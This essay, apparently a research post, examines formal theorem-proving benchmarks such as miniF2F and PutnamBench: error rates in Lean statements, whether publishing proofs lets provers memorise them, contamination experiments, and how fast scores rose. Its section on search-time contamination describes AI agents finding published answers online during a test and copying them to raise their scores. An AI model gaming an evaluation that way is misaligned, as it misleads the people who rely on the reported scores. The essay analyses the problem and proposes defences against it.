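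A 2003 problem shows why such errors also get past careful readers. Three points A, B and C are equally far apart on a circle of radius 1, and P is a point inside it. The theorem says that the distances PA, PB and PC are the sides of a triangle whose area depends only on how far P is from the centre. The formal statement required the distances AB, AC and BC to be equal. This is also true when A, B and C are the same point, because all three distances are then zero, but that case is easy to miss. If that point is (1, 0), then P = (0.5, 0) gives a triangle with sides of 0.5, while P = (0, 0.5) gives one with sides of about 1.118. The areas differ even though P is 0.5 from the centre in both cases, so the statement was false. The correction adds the condition that A and B are different points.

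The 28 flawed statements are about 4% of the benchmark. This is a lower bound on the errors at release because it excludes those repaired before Aleph's runs. It probably also misses errors that made a statement too easy, since finding a proof gives little reason to recheck the statement.

Automatic checks give another lower bound on the number of errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran programs that search Lean statements for counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses and other faults over 13 versions of five benchmarks, and found 398 faults with a machine-checked certificate. This total makes faults seem more widespread than they are, because half of them (199) are axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench, and many of the versions share the same problems. The figure for FormalMath, the largest benchmark in the audit, is easier to interpret.

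| Benchmark | What was counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | unprovable statements | 16 of 488 | 3% |
| miniF2F | excessively simplified statements | 81 of 488 | 17% |
| PutnamBench | statements corrected during Aleph's runs | 28 of 672 | 4% |
| FormalMath | counterexamples found automatically | 55 in 5,560 | 1% |

On this evidence, a few percent of the statements in an unproved benchmark are likely to be false. Checks for weakened statements have found several times as many. A few false statements barely lower a weak prover's score. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 false statements from four datasets, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of them and Kimina Prover solved two, while neither had solved any before. When provers score close to 100%, the same few percent can decide their ranking.

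### Proving a statement without publishing the proof

These counts are a good reason to write proofs, but a weaker reason to publish them. A benchmark maker can prove every statement, correct the ones that fail and keep the proofs private. PutnamBench is close to an example of this. Its makers accepted 28 corrections from a company that has not released its proofs, and they could judge a correction like the one to the 2003 problem from a short explanation in English.

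Provers can also look for disproofs. According to Logical Intelligence, Aleph produced counterexamples to 15 of PutnamBench's statements. Publishing a counterexample reveals very little, because the makers are about to replace the statement it refutes, and it usually doesn't show how to prove the corrected one. Makers who withhold all proofs to avoid contamination can therefore still publish all the disproofs.

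This arrangement depends on the people who hold the proofs. For simplicity, Logical Intelligence left the problems whose statements needed changing out of its first report on PutnamBench, and it investigated some of them thoroughly only in its third run. Meanwhile, other teams were competing on a benchmark that still contained the errors. Outsiders also have to trust that the checking was done properly. If all 672 proofs are valid, no statement in the corrected PutnamBench can be false, but some may still be too weak. The quickest way to find those would be to read the shortest proofs and see whether they skip the hard part, as the CombiBench proof did, but only the company and the people it has sent the proofs to can do that.

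Ospanov and colleagues supply a compiled proof for every problem in miniF2F-v2, their corrected version of miniF2F, and know of no remaining errors. Yet Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that their programs found eight certified faults in each of its two variants, including three counterexamples. Lean cannot accept both a proof and a counterexample for the same statement, so either the two teams compiled different files or one of them made a mistake. Anyone with a computer can repeat the check and settle this, because the statements and proofs are public.

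Proofs also help when Mathlib changes. Its developers revise definitions, which can make a benchmark statement stop compiling or change its meaning without an error. If a stored proof no longer compiles after an update, a maintainer knows to check that problem, though the cause is often just a renamed theorem. The benchmark's makers can run this test on private proofs for as long as they maintain it. Once they stop, someone else can take over the test only if the proofs are public.

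Publishing proofs does much less to expose weakened statements, the most common kind of error. Goedel-V2 had proved 42 of the 45 oversimplified statements in miniF2F's test half, and those proofs did not reveal the problem. Ospanov and colleagues found it by comparing the statements with the original problems, which anyone can do without a proof. AI can only partly take over this comparison. In a test on 92 problems with known errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning found 87% of the mismatches, but 70% of its warnings were false alarms, so people still had to check them.

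Anyone can copy a public benchmark and correct the copy, so public corrections can leave different versions in use. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used versions of miniF2F, some with corrections that others lack, and note that papers often don't specify which version was used. A published proof shows only that the exact statement it proves is true, and the same problem may still be stated falsely in another team's copy.

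## How hard is it to make a model reproduce a published proof?

The case for withholding proofs assumes that a prover can easily repeat the ones it has seen. Yousefzadeh and Cao deny this, but the difficulty depends on how a proof reaches the system. The proof may appear a few times in the web text used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general material. Developers may deliberately fine-tune a model on it. Or a system with internet access may find the proof during the test, in which case it doesn't have to remember anything.

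### Passing exposure in pretraining

By 2023 researchers had found that language models memorise mainly text that recurs often in their training data, and that larger models memorise more. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues measured both effects on benchmark questions in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). They trained small language models on web text mixed with questions and answers from seven multiple-choice tests, and left out other questions from the same tests. The table gives the share of questions that two of the models answered correctly. Size is in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

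| Model size | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

Four copies had little effect on the small model but a strong effect on the large one. With 144 copies, model size no longer mattered.

Later training on other text reduces these gains. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and showed it benchmark questions four times. Its accuracy on them rose by 17 percentage points on average. After they continued ordinary training for 13% of the remaining time, 87% of the gain had disappeared. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated this experiment on newer OLMo models and found the same decline, although 144 copies still had a measurable effect at the end.

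Timing matters too. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models of one and eight billion parameters on text with passages, biographies and test questions inserted at known points. If they inserted the material only in the first quarter of training, the finished model hadn't memorised it. If they inserted it only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they spread the copies evenly. A larger training set also diluted the effect. Even so, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on three of the test sets when the whole training set had 100 billion tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which language models read and write.)

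Most of these tests ask the model to choose an answer or supply a few words. A slight preference for the right option earns the point, whereas a prover has to write out the whole proof. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to that. It used MATH, a collection of competition problems in plain English with 5,000 test problems and their written solutions. The researchers trained dozens of models from scratch on web text, varying the number of copies of the test set in it from none to 3,162. Each model then had to write solutions, which counted as correct if the final answer was right.

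Models that had seen ten copies or fewer did about as well as models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. A single copy made the solutions more predictable to a model, but not enough for it to produce correct answers. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell to almost zero, so the models had memorized texts rather than learned methods. Such memorization would help on a Lean benchmark, because the formal statement is the same string of characters in every test. It would help less if the makers corrected the statement or if the tester used another of the several versions of miniF2F.

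These results support Yousefzadeh and Cao when a proof appears on the web once or twice. Developers often remove duplicates from web text before training, as was done for the corpus Wei and colleagues used, so even a widely copied file may appear in the training data only a few times. But the threshold of about 100 copies comes from models with at most 344 million parameters, and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, is more than a thousand times that size. Larger models memorise from fewer copies, while larger training sets weaken the effect of each copy, and no one has measured the net effect for a Lean proof in a leading model.

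### Training on the proofs deliberately

A developer who wants a model to know the proofs can repeat them as often as necessary and put them at the end of training. The amount of text is not an obstacle. *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (Yousefzadeh, Cao and Ospanov, 2024), the paper behind Yousefzadeh's release of IMO proofs, reports 5,880 lines of Lean in all, or about 106,000 tokens at roughly 18 tokens per line. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and Schaeffer and colleagues' small models learned to answer nearly all of it from memory.

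If there is an obstacle, it is the length of individual proofs. The longest MATH solution in that experiment had 1,949 tokens, and some formal proofs are more than ten times as long.

Further training can also make a model forget proofs it has learned. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their contaminated models on MATH's official training problems, which are different from the test problems. This helped models that had seen few copies of the test set, but models that had seen more than ten became worse at predicting the test solutions. The models were getting better at new problems while forgetting the solutions they had seen. A prover that trains on benchmark proofs and then goes through months of reinforcement learning on other theorems might forget some of the proofs in the same way, unless its developers keep them in the training data.

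The direct test would be to fine-tune a model on a benchmark's formal proofs and then test it on the same theorems. Nobody had done this when Yousefzadeh and Cao raised the question in July 2025, and no one appears to have published such a test since. The materials are available, because the corrected miniF2F of Ospanov and colleagues has a compiled proof for every problem. For now, the arguments on both sides rest on arithmetic and indirect evidence.

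### The arithmetic of a long proof

Suppose a model has memorised a proof imperfectly, so that it writes each token correctly with probability p, regardless of the tokens before it. It then reproduces all n tokens of the proof with probability pⁿ.

With p = 0.999, a proof of 200 tokens succeeds 82% of the time. A proof of 24,000 tokens succeeds about four times in a hundred billion. That second length is realistic. The proof of problem 6 from the 1985 IMO in Yousefzadeh and colleagues' collection has 1,310 lines, which is about 24,000 tokens at 18 to a line. The same assumption gives these figures for other problems in miniF2F:

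| IMO problem | Lines of Lean | Tokens (rough) | Success if p = 0.999 | Success if p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959, problem 1 | 9 | 160 | 85% | 98% |
| 1964, problem 2 | 50 | 900 | 41% | 91% |
| 1965, problem 2 | 210 | 3,800 | 2% | 68% |
| 1992, problem 1 | 480 | 8,600 | 0.02% | 42% |
| 1985, problem 6 | 1,310 | 24,000 | almost never | 9% |

Small improvements in p greatly raise the chance of reproducing a long proof. Cutting the error rate from one token in 1,000 to one in 10,000 raises that chance from practically zero to 9% for the longest proof. Repeated attempts raise it further. If each attempt independently has a 9% chance, at least one of 32 succeeds with probability 1 − 0.91³², or about 95%. At p = 0.999, 32 attempts still leave the chance practically zero for the 1985 problem, but they raise it from 2% to about 50% for the 1965 problem.

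On this simple model, both sides are right about some proofs. Even poor memorisation is enough to reproduce a nine-line proof, but a thousand-line proof requires almost perfect recall. PutnamBench would be harder to memorise than miniF2F, since Aleph's proofs of PutnamBench problems average 924 lines.

### Why the calculation is too simple

The calculation assumes that the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1, the model follows its probabilities exactly. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token, so it fails to reproduce the proof only if a wrong token is the most probable one at some point. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.999 would therefore reproduce the entire 24,000-token proof at temperature 0.

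Schaeffer and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind. At low temperatures, the length of a solution made almost no difference to heavily contaminated models. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut such models' scores by a factor of up to 40. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, the same increase reduced accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. People who test provers usually use some randomness to get varied attempts, but a developer who only wanted to replay known proofs could turn it off.

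The assumption that every token is equally risky is also wrong. A model that has correctly written the first half of a memorised text has more to go on, so the next token usually becomes easier. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this with a formula. They measure the model's surprise at the correct token, meaning the negative logarithm of its probability. At position t the surprise is roughly E + A·t^(−α), where E is the part that never goes away, A sets the size of the part that shrinks, and α is the speed at which it shrinks. Adding up the surprise over T tokens gives the chance of reproducing all of them:

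P(T) ≈ exp( −E·(T − 1) − A·(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α) )

If E is above zero, the chance of reproducing the text falls exponentially with its length. The table above shows this case, with E = 0.001 or 0.0001 and A = 0. If E is close to zero and α is below 1, the chance falls more slowly but still approaches zero. If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the chance levels off above zero as the text gets longer. The researchers call this deterministic lock-in and found it in heavily contaminated models.

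Suppose, for illustration, that E = 0, A = 0.5 and α = 1.5. The model then reproduces a 200-token proof 39% of the time and a 24,000-token proof 37% of the time, because nearly all the risk of departing from the proof comes at the start. If this lock-in extends to long formal proofs, their length hardly protects them from being reproduced. Whether it does is unknown, since the formula was fitted to much shorter texts.

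A prover doesn't have to reproduce the published proof exactly, either. Lean accepts any valid proof, so a different variable name or a superfluous hint does no harm. A valid proof can also be far shorter than the published one. *Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shortened machine-written Lean proofs of miniF2F problems by 88% on average and of PutnamBench problems by 70%. Proofs written by people probably have less to cut, but a developer could still shorten the published proofs before training on them, and the arithmetic above shows how much easier that would make the task.

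Finally, a wrong token needn't ruin a half-remembered proof, because Lean reports where the proof fails and why, and the model can use those messages to fix it. Yousefzadeh and colleagues gave o3-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, the 1,329 lemmas from their IMO proofs. It proved 6.0% of them at the first try, 18.4% after up to five rounds of automatic error messages and 23.8% after up to ten. Some of that gain may come from having more tries. In *Compile to Compress* (2026), however, provers that learned to revise their proofs from Lean's output improved by more than extra training on solved problems could explain, since extra training without revision brought only small or inconsistent gains.

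Checking a proof in pieces helps even more. Suppose the 24,000-token proof is divided into 120 lemmas of 200 tokens, and the model gets up to four tries at each lemma, with Lean checking each try. At p = 0.999, a single try at a lemma works 82% of the time, and the chance that all 120 lemmas succeed is about 88%. The same model would have a chance of four in a hundred billion of writing the whole proof correctly in one try. This method works for systems that can call Lean as they write, but not for provers that write a whole proof in one go.

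Together, these corrections mostly weaken Yousefzadeh and Cao's argument. A developer who wants a high score doesn't need a model that recites every long proof perfectly in one attempt, though training one may well be difficult, as they suggest.

### Provers that may have seen the proofs

An unplanned experiment comes closest to testing whether a model can reproduce a benchmark's own formal proofs. The developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 trained it on the validation half of miniF2F and gave no score for that half. Yousefzadeh and Cao then ran the model on those problems, with 32 attempts at each, and it solved 64%. If its training data included proofs of all 244 problems, it failed to reproduce about 88 of them.

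But the model may have seen proofs for only some of the problems, as Yousefzadeh and Cao point out. In the extreme case, if it saw proofs for exactly the 64% it later solved, it would have reproduced every proof it saw. The model may also have learned more of the proofs and lost them in later training. We therefore can't tell from the score whether the model memorises formal proofs easily or can't memorise them.

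Other provers' scores don't settle whether memorised proofs explain the 64% solved in 32 attempts. *LEAN-GitHub* (2024) reports that its own prover solved 63.9% of the validation half and 54.5% of the test half, and that DeepSeek's earlier prover solved 60.2% and 52.0%. These are cumulative scores, which probably took many more attempts, so 64% in 32 attempts is a stronger result, but not by enough to suggest memorisation. Both provers also did better on the validation half than on the test half, which could mean that the validation problems are easier or that their developers had trained them on those problems too.

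Kimina Prover's 3-line attempt at problem 6 from the 1985 IMO is even weaker evidence. The prover did not reproduce the known proof, which is over 1,200 lines long, but it may never have seen that proof. Yousefzadeh announced the full set of proofs in March 2025, and Kimina's developers described their prover in April. The comparison shows how far the prover was from a solution, but not what it would have produced if it had been trained on the known proof.

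The provers of that time had trouble writing long proofs of new theorems. In Yousefzadeh and colleagues' tests, neither Goedel Prover nor DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 proved any of the 459 lemmas whose reference proofs had more than ten lines. Kimina Prover could write proofs of a few hundred lines, which Yousefzadeh and Cao attribute partly to a larger context length, the amount of text a model can handle at once. A model can't write a proof in one piece if it doesn't fit within this limit, however often the model has trained on it. Length has since become less of an obstacle. According to *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), some recent systems have reported scores of 100% on miniF2F, so they can write a valid proof of even its longest problems, whether from memory or not.

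### When Lean or Mathlib changes

A model can reproduce a published proof exactly and still fail if the proof no longer compiles. The change from Lean 3 to Lean 4 broke old proofs, and models trained on both languages can mix them up. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) reports that o3-mini, when asked for a Lean 4 proof about the sum of the first n positive integers, opened it with "begin", as in Lean 3. The paper attributes this to models having seen much more of the older language.

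Proofs also break between versions of Lean 4, because Lean and Mathlib developers rename theorems and change how tactics behave. Lu and colleagues took 194 machine-written proofs of miniF2F problems that worked in version 4.19 and ran them in later versions. All still worked in version 4.20.1, 187 in version 4.22, 141 in version 4.26 and 140 (72%) in version 4.29. After the proofs were shortened, 166 still worked in version 4.29, although on PutnamBench the shortened proofs did worse than the originals.

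Large projects break more often because a single error anywhere is enough. Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, describes an archive of Lean projects that AI agents maintain. In one upgrade, 100 of its 143 projects failed to compile, and in another only 3 of 148 did. (By Ilin's own account, AI wrote almost all of the paper, including the part with these counts.)

Sometimes the statement changes along with the library. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of a ProofNet theorem about perfect sets. When ProofNet appeared, Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set, so the benchmark spelled one out. A later version uses the definition Mathlib has since added. The two definitions mean the same thing to a mathematician, but a proof of the old statement doesn't work for the new one until someone proves in Lean that the definitions are equivalent.

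This protects a benchmark less than you would expect from the numbers. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) notes that every project built on Mathlib must either upgrade and repair what breaks, or stay on an old release and miss later corrections. If a benchmark stays on the release that the published proofs use, they all keep working. If it upgrades, most short proofs survive, and a broken one is still a good start. Ilin's agents got the archive to compile again after each upgrade by repairing old proofs, which is much less work than finding new ones. A prover that remembers an outdated proof and can read Lean's error messages also only has to repair it.

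### Looking the proof up during the test

Many AI systems now work as agents that can run programs, search the web and read pages before they answer. An agent that finds a published solution can copy it without having trained on it. Researchers call this search-time contamination.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent came across the answers to test questions while searching the web. They used six sets of medical questions and tested mainly Tongyi Deep Research. They recorded every page that the agent opened and had another model check whether the page gave the answer. The agent came across the answer to about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older collection from Indian medical entrance exams that many websites reproduce, and about 1% of those in MedXpertQA, a newer collection.

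An agent that finds the answer generally uses it. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was right 19% of the time just before it opened a page containing the answer and 79% of the time just after. These figures exaggerate the change, because the researchers counted the agent as wrong whenever it hadn't yet given an answer. Its final answers to these questions were right more than 90% of the time. Finding only the benchmark's website, or a page with the question but no answer, did not reliably help.

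The effect on overall scores was smaller, at most about 4%. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent from Google, opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. But finding the answers helped little because the agent could already answer almost all the questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

No one appears to have measured how often agents find formal proofs in this way. The medical rates don't carry over, but there are reasons to expect a larger effect on hard theorems. A model can sometimes guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, but a prover gets no marks for a theorem it can't prove, so copying a proof takes it from nothing to full marks. Long proofs are the hardest to memorise, but they are as easy to copy as short ones. An agent can download a file of 1,310 lines and submit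 it with a short command, without having to reproduce its 24,000 tokens correctly. The proofs may also be easy to find, since the names of miniF2F's theorems often give the competition, year and problem number, which make good search terms. The main remaining obstacle is that the published proof may use a different version of Lean or of the statement, and the agent can often fix that.

Yousefzadeh and Cao's reply to the chain of assumptions about saturation therefore has a gap. They argue that it is difficult to train a model to reproduce the proofs, which may be true, but an agent with web access can use a published proof without any training. Their other answer, open training data, doesn't solve this either, because a score can come from copying even if outsiders search the whole training set and find no benchmark proofs in it.

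Withholding the proofs blocks this kind of copying until someone else posts them, but it doesn't stop an agent from finding an informal proof online and translating it into Lean. Turning off web access during the test prevents both, whether or not the proofs are public, which is why Wang and colleagues recommend testing agents in closed environments. If a benchmark is always run offline, the risk that agents will look up the proofs is not a reason to withhold them.

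Some proofs may be available even offline. The Mathlib repository includes an archive of proofs of several IMO problems, and an agent that can read those files can copy from them. Testers can delete the archive, but they can't forbid all searching, because looking up theorems in Mathlib is a normal part of writing a Lean proof. ReProver, one of the provers that Yousefzadeh and colleagues tested, has a retrieval step for this. Testers therefore have to decide which files a prover may search, and a theorem that is a legitimate tool for one problem may be most of the solution to another.

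## Which lasted longer, miniF2F with public proofs or PutnamBench with private ones?

miniF2F lasted longer. Provers needed almost four years to solve nearly all of its test problems, but only 18 months to solve nearly all of PutnamBench. Yet some of miniF2F's proofs were public, while PutnamBench's makers had asked everyone to keep theirs private. If published proofs were the main thing that wears a benchmark out, PutnamBench should have lasted longer. The comparison isn't that simple, though, because miniF2F appeared three years earlier, when provers were far weaker.

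### Three slow years and a fast one

The best score on miniF2F's test half rose slowly at first. GPT-f solved 29.2% of the problems in 2021, with eight attempts at each. Yousefzadeh and Cao report that a system that searched a tree of possible proof steps reached about 40% in 2022. In May 2024, *DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, 2024) reported 52% for a model that wrote each proof in one go.

When Rute asked how much computation the 52% had required, Xin explained that it counted every problem that any version of the model had solved in any of the team's runs. It was therefore not a pass@k score. With 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 45.5%. Rute estimated that the largest run, with 65,536 attempts, had taken about three hours per theorem, and feared an "arms race" in which teams would raise their scores by using more computers. Xin defended the combined figure as an approximation of what the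 model could do with unlimited attempts. Rute replied that with unlimited attempts almost any prover should score close to 100%, because its chance of writing a correct proof is hardly ever exactly zero.

In 2025 scores climbed much faster. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, compare that year's open provers that write a whole proof at once, on miniF2F's test half:

| Prover | Released | Few attempts | Many attempts |
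|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover | February 2025 | 57.6% (32) | 62.7% (3,200) |
| Self-Play Theorem Prover | February 2025 | 61.2% (128) | 67.6% (25,600) |
| Kimina-Prover Preview | April 2025 | 68.9% (32) | 80.7% (8,192) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 82.4% (32) | 88.9% (8,192) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | July–August 2025 | 88.1% (32) | 92.2% (8,192) |

Better models contributed more to this rise than extra attempts did. Between February and the summer, the best score with 32 attempts rose by about 30 points. Raising the number of attempts from 32 to 8,192 added only 4 points for Goedel-Prover-V2 and 12 for Kimina-Prover. With 32 attempts each, a small version of Goedel-Prover-V2 beat DeepSeek-Prover-V2, even though DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is about 80 times as large. But some attempts take more work than others. Goedel-Prover-V2 reasons at length before it writes a proof and can use up to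 30,000 tokens per attempt.

ByteDance's Seed-Prover all but finished the benchmark in July 2025. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Prover*, describe a model that proves useful lemmas before it tackles the theorem itself, and revises its work when Lean reports an error. They ran it at three levels of effort:

- In the light setting, it makes 8 to 16 attempts and revises each one up to 8 to 16 times, which takes an hour or two.
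- In the medium setting, it also applies the light procedure to any difficult lemma it has failed to prove. The finished proof can run to more than 1,000 lines.
- In the heavy setting, it starts by proposing about 5,000 conjectures related to the problem and tries to prove or disprove each of them. This takes days.

Seed-Prover's medium setting solved all but one problem in each half of miniF2F. Its heavy setting then solved the remaining validation problem but not the remaining test problem, so the final score on the test half was 243 out of 244, or 99.6%. This result came about 47 months after the miniF2F paper and 50 months after the benchmark's first release.

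Corrections to miniF2F raised the highest possible score. Ospanov and colleagues counted 13 unprovable statements in the original test set, so nobody could have scored above 94.7% without a corrected copy.

### PutnamBench in 25 months

At first, systems solved almost none of PutnamBench's problems. The systems in the table down to Seed-Prover are language models, most of them trained to write Lean proofs. Hilbert and Aleph divide a problem into parts and work on each part separately.

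| Date | System | Solved | Share | Attempts or budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | GPT-4o | 1 of 640 | 0.2% | 10 attempts |
| March 2025 | Self-Play Theorem Prover | 8 of 657 | 1.2% | 4,096 attempts |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | 7% | 1,024 attempts |
| July–August 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 13% | 184 attempts |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 331 of 657 | 50% | medium setting |
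| September 2025 | Hilbert | 462 of 660 | 70% | repeated division into subproblems |
| December 2025 | Aleph | 500 of 660 | 76% | $100 per problem |
| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 580 of 660 | 88% | not comparable |
| January 2026 | Aleph | 668 of 672 | 99.4% | up to $1,000 per problem |
| August 2026 | Aleph | 672 of 672 | 100% | up to $500 more for the last few |

The totals differ because the makers kept adding problems. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025), for instance, used 644 problems and noted that the set had since grown to 658. The figure for Seed-Prover 1.5 comes from Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench*, a page on a site that collects benchmark scores, and is less certain than the others, but it fits Logical Intelligence's report of 6 January 2026, which gives 581 as the previous best on the official leaderboard.

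PutnamBench still looked very hard in March 2025, when Tsoukalas and colleagues gave four general-purpose models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one attempt at each of its 657 problems. None solved any. Many of the proofs looked right but failed because of faulty syntax. Tsoukalas predicted that an agent using Claude could take first place if it could revise its proofs over several rounds. This was a good prediction about the method, if not the model, since Seed-Prover, Hilbert and Aleph all revise their proofs after checking them in Lean.

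Seed-Prover proved 201 problems in its light setting, and using the medium setting on the rest brought the total to 331. Two months later, *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system built from existing models. A specialised prover first tries the theorem four times. If that fails, a general-purpose model writes an informal proof, turns it into a Lean outline with gaps, and passes each gap to the prover as a smaller theorem. If neither model can fill a gap, the system divides it in the same way.

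Hilbert's score on PutnamBench depended heavily on which general-purpose model it used. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it solved 462 problems. With gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, it solved only 88, according to Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September 2025*. On miniF2F the gap was far smaller, 99.2% against 90.8%. So in September 2025 PutnamBench was still hard for researchers who used only downloadable models, even though the leading systems were well on their way to solving all of it.

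Aleph solved the rest by spending more on each problem it had failed to solve. Its first run, with a limit of $100 per problem, solved 500. With the limit raised to $300, it solved another 137. Logical Intelligence then spent up to $1,000 on each of the remaining 35, and Aleph solved 31 of them, which took 26 hours each on average. Solving the last four, in August 2026, added about $4,300 to the total cost.

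Logical Intelligence describes the January result as a "single attempt per problem", which is true only in the sense that it launched each problem once per run. Within a launch, Aleph could send thousands of partial proofs to Lean for checking, and it made more than 37,000 checks for one problem. Counting attempts made sense for provers that wrote a proof and stopped, but it is not very informative for a system like Aleph. Money or computing time would be a better basis for comparison.

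### What became of the olympiad problems

In March 2025, Yousefzadeh announced a release of IMO proofs that allows a closer look at whether publication helps provers. The test half of miniF2F contains 20 olympiad problems, and when Yousefzadeh and colleagues began, they knew of public formal proofs for only 6. They wrote proofs of the other 14, new proofs of 3 of those 6, and proofs of 3 problems from 2022 and 2023 that are not in miniF2F.

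The 1,329 lemmas came from 13 of the proofs, and the best prover at the time solved 39% of them. Most were intermediate steps restated as separate theorems. Yousefzadeh and colleagues made more by adding proved steps to the hypotheses of a harder theorem, which left less to prove. They wanted developers to keep miniF2F's test half separate from training data, and did not recommend training on the full proofs. They offered the lemmas for finding where a model goes wrong.

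In July 2025 Yousefzadeh and Cao wrote that the best provers still could not prove most of the released miniF2F problems. This was plausible at the time, because DeepSeek-Prover-V2's best result left 27 test problems unsolved, and those could have included most of the 20 olympiad problems. But Seed-Prover appeared the same month and missed only one problem in the test half, so it had proved 19 of the 20.

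The table shows what is known about the 17 miniF2F problems in the release.

| Problems | Length of released proof | Machine proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 P1 and 1964 P2 | 9 and 50 lines | DeepSeek-Prover, by May 2024 |
| 1965 P2 and 1983 P6 | 210 and 180 lines | DeepSeek-Prover, by May 2024 |
| Twelve others, from 1960 to 1997 | 30 to 1,310 lines | Seed-Prover, by July 2025 at the latest |
| Algebra problem 6 from the 2007 shortlist | 570 lines | neither Seed-Prover nor Hilbert |

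Two of the 14 "missing" proofs had therefore been public for more than nine months. Xin had posted DeepSeek-Prover's proofs of the 1965 and 1983 problems in the discussion of the 52% score. The proof of the 1965 problem is four lines long. It splits the problem into cases by the order of the three unknowns and uses the nlinarith tactic for every case. Yousefzadeh and colleagues' proof of the same problem has 210 lines, so the length of a published proof is evidently a poor guide to how hard the problem is for a machine.

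The clearest case is the only test problem that Seed-Prover failed to solve, even after days of computation in its heaviest setting. It is the sixth algebra problem on the 2007 IMO shortlist, the set of candidates from which that year's problems were chosen. The release includes a complete formal proof under the label "2007 P6", which Yousefzadeh identified as a shortlist problem. (Myers objected to the label, since the problem never appeared in an IMO.) That proof had already been public for almost five months when Seed-Prover failed to solve the problem. Hilbert missed two test problems in September 2025, including this one.

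That is good evidence that putting a proof online doesn't automatically enable a prover to produce it, but it doesn't show that training on the proof would have failed. Chen and colleagues trained Seed-Prover on open datasets and on problems they had formalised themselves, and they don't mention the olympiad release. They also built it on a general language model whose training text they don't describe. Seed-Prover may never have seen the proof. If so, the published proof did no damage because nobody had used it, and that could change with the next model.

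A better test would compare olympiad problems that have published formal proofs with others that don't. After March 2025, all 20 olympiad problems in miniF2F's test half had public proofs, so that half alone could no longer provide the comparison. The validation half has 20 more, which the release did not target. Seed-Prover solved all 20 of those and 19 of the 20 in the test half. The published proofs gave it no visible advantage, but scores this high left little room for one to show. The comparison is also imperfect because some validation problems had public proofs elsewhere, and developers train more freely on the validation half.

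The comparison requires a prover that can solve perhaps half of the problems, and a list of which ones it solved. Chen and colleagues tested Seed-Prover on 155 past IMO problems, and it proved 121. They break this result down by subject and difficulty, but identify the individual problems solved only for geometry, which a separate program handles. Lin and colleagues collected 360 olympiad problems for a new benchmark and charted which IMO problems people have already solved in Lean, but they report their prover's result as an overall score, without separating the problems that have public proofs.

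Even with complete lists, the comparison could be biased, because people tend to formalise the solutions that are easiest to write in Lean, and the problems they solve are also easier for provers. Problems with public proofs would therefore have a higher success rate even if no model had seen the proofs. Matching the problems by subject, age and difficulty would remove some of this bias.

### Lifetimes from the same starting score

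miniF2F lasted longer than PutnamBench. Provers took about 47 months from publication to score 99% on miniF2F and about 18 months on PutnamBench. PutnamBench lasted 25 months if we count until Aleph had solved every problem. Provers reached 99% sooner on PutnamBench even though they started at 0.2% there, compared with 29% on miniF2F.

It is fairer to start both clocks at the same score. The result depends heavily on which score one picks:

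| Starting score | miniF2F reached it | PutnamBench reached it | miniF2F: months to 99% | PutnamBench: months to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30% | September 2021 | July 2025 | 47 | 5 |
| 50% | May 2024 | July 2025 | 14 | 5 |
| 70% | February 2025 | September 2025 | 5 | 3 |

Counting from a score of 30%, miniF2F appears to have lasted nine times as long as PutnamBench. Counting from 70%, the gap is only about two months. BFS-Prover, a system that searches for a proof step by step, passed 70% on miniF2F in February 2025. The March 2025 release may have shortened miniF2F's last stage a little. A simpler explanation for most of the change is that provers improved slowly during miniF2F's early stages, while PutnamBench went through nearly all of its stages in 2025. Without any public proofs, miniF2F would probably have had much the same slow start.

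Dates matter less if we compare the same systems on both benchmarks. Self-Play Theorem Prover was the best system on PutnamBench in March 2025 and among the best on miniF2F. Seed-Prover led both in July. From the first system to the second, the score rose from 65.0% (with 3,200 attempts) to 99.6% on miniF2F, and from 1.2% to 50.4% on PutnamBench.

Percentage points are a poor measure of this progress, because a score can't rise above 100%. The odds, meaning the number of solved problems divided by the number of unsolved ones, have no such ceiling:

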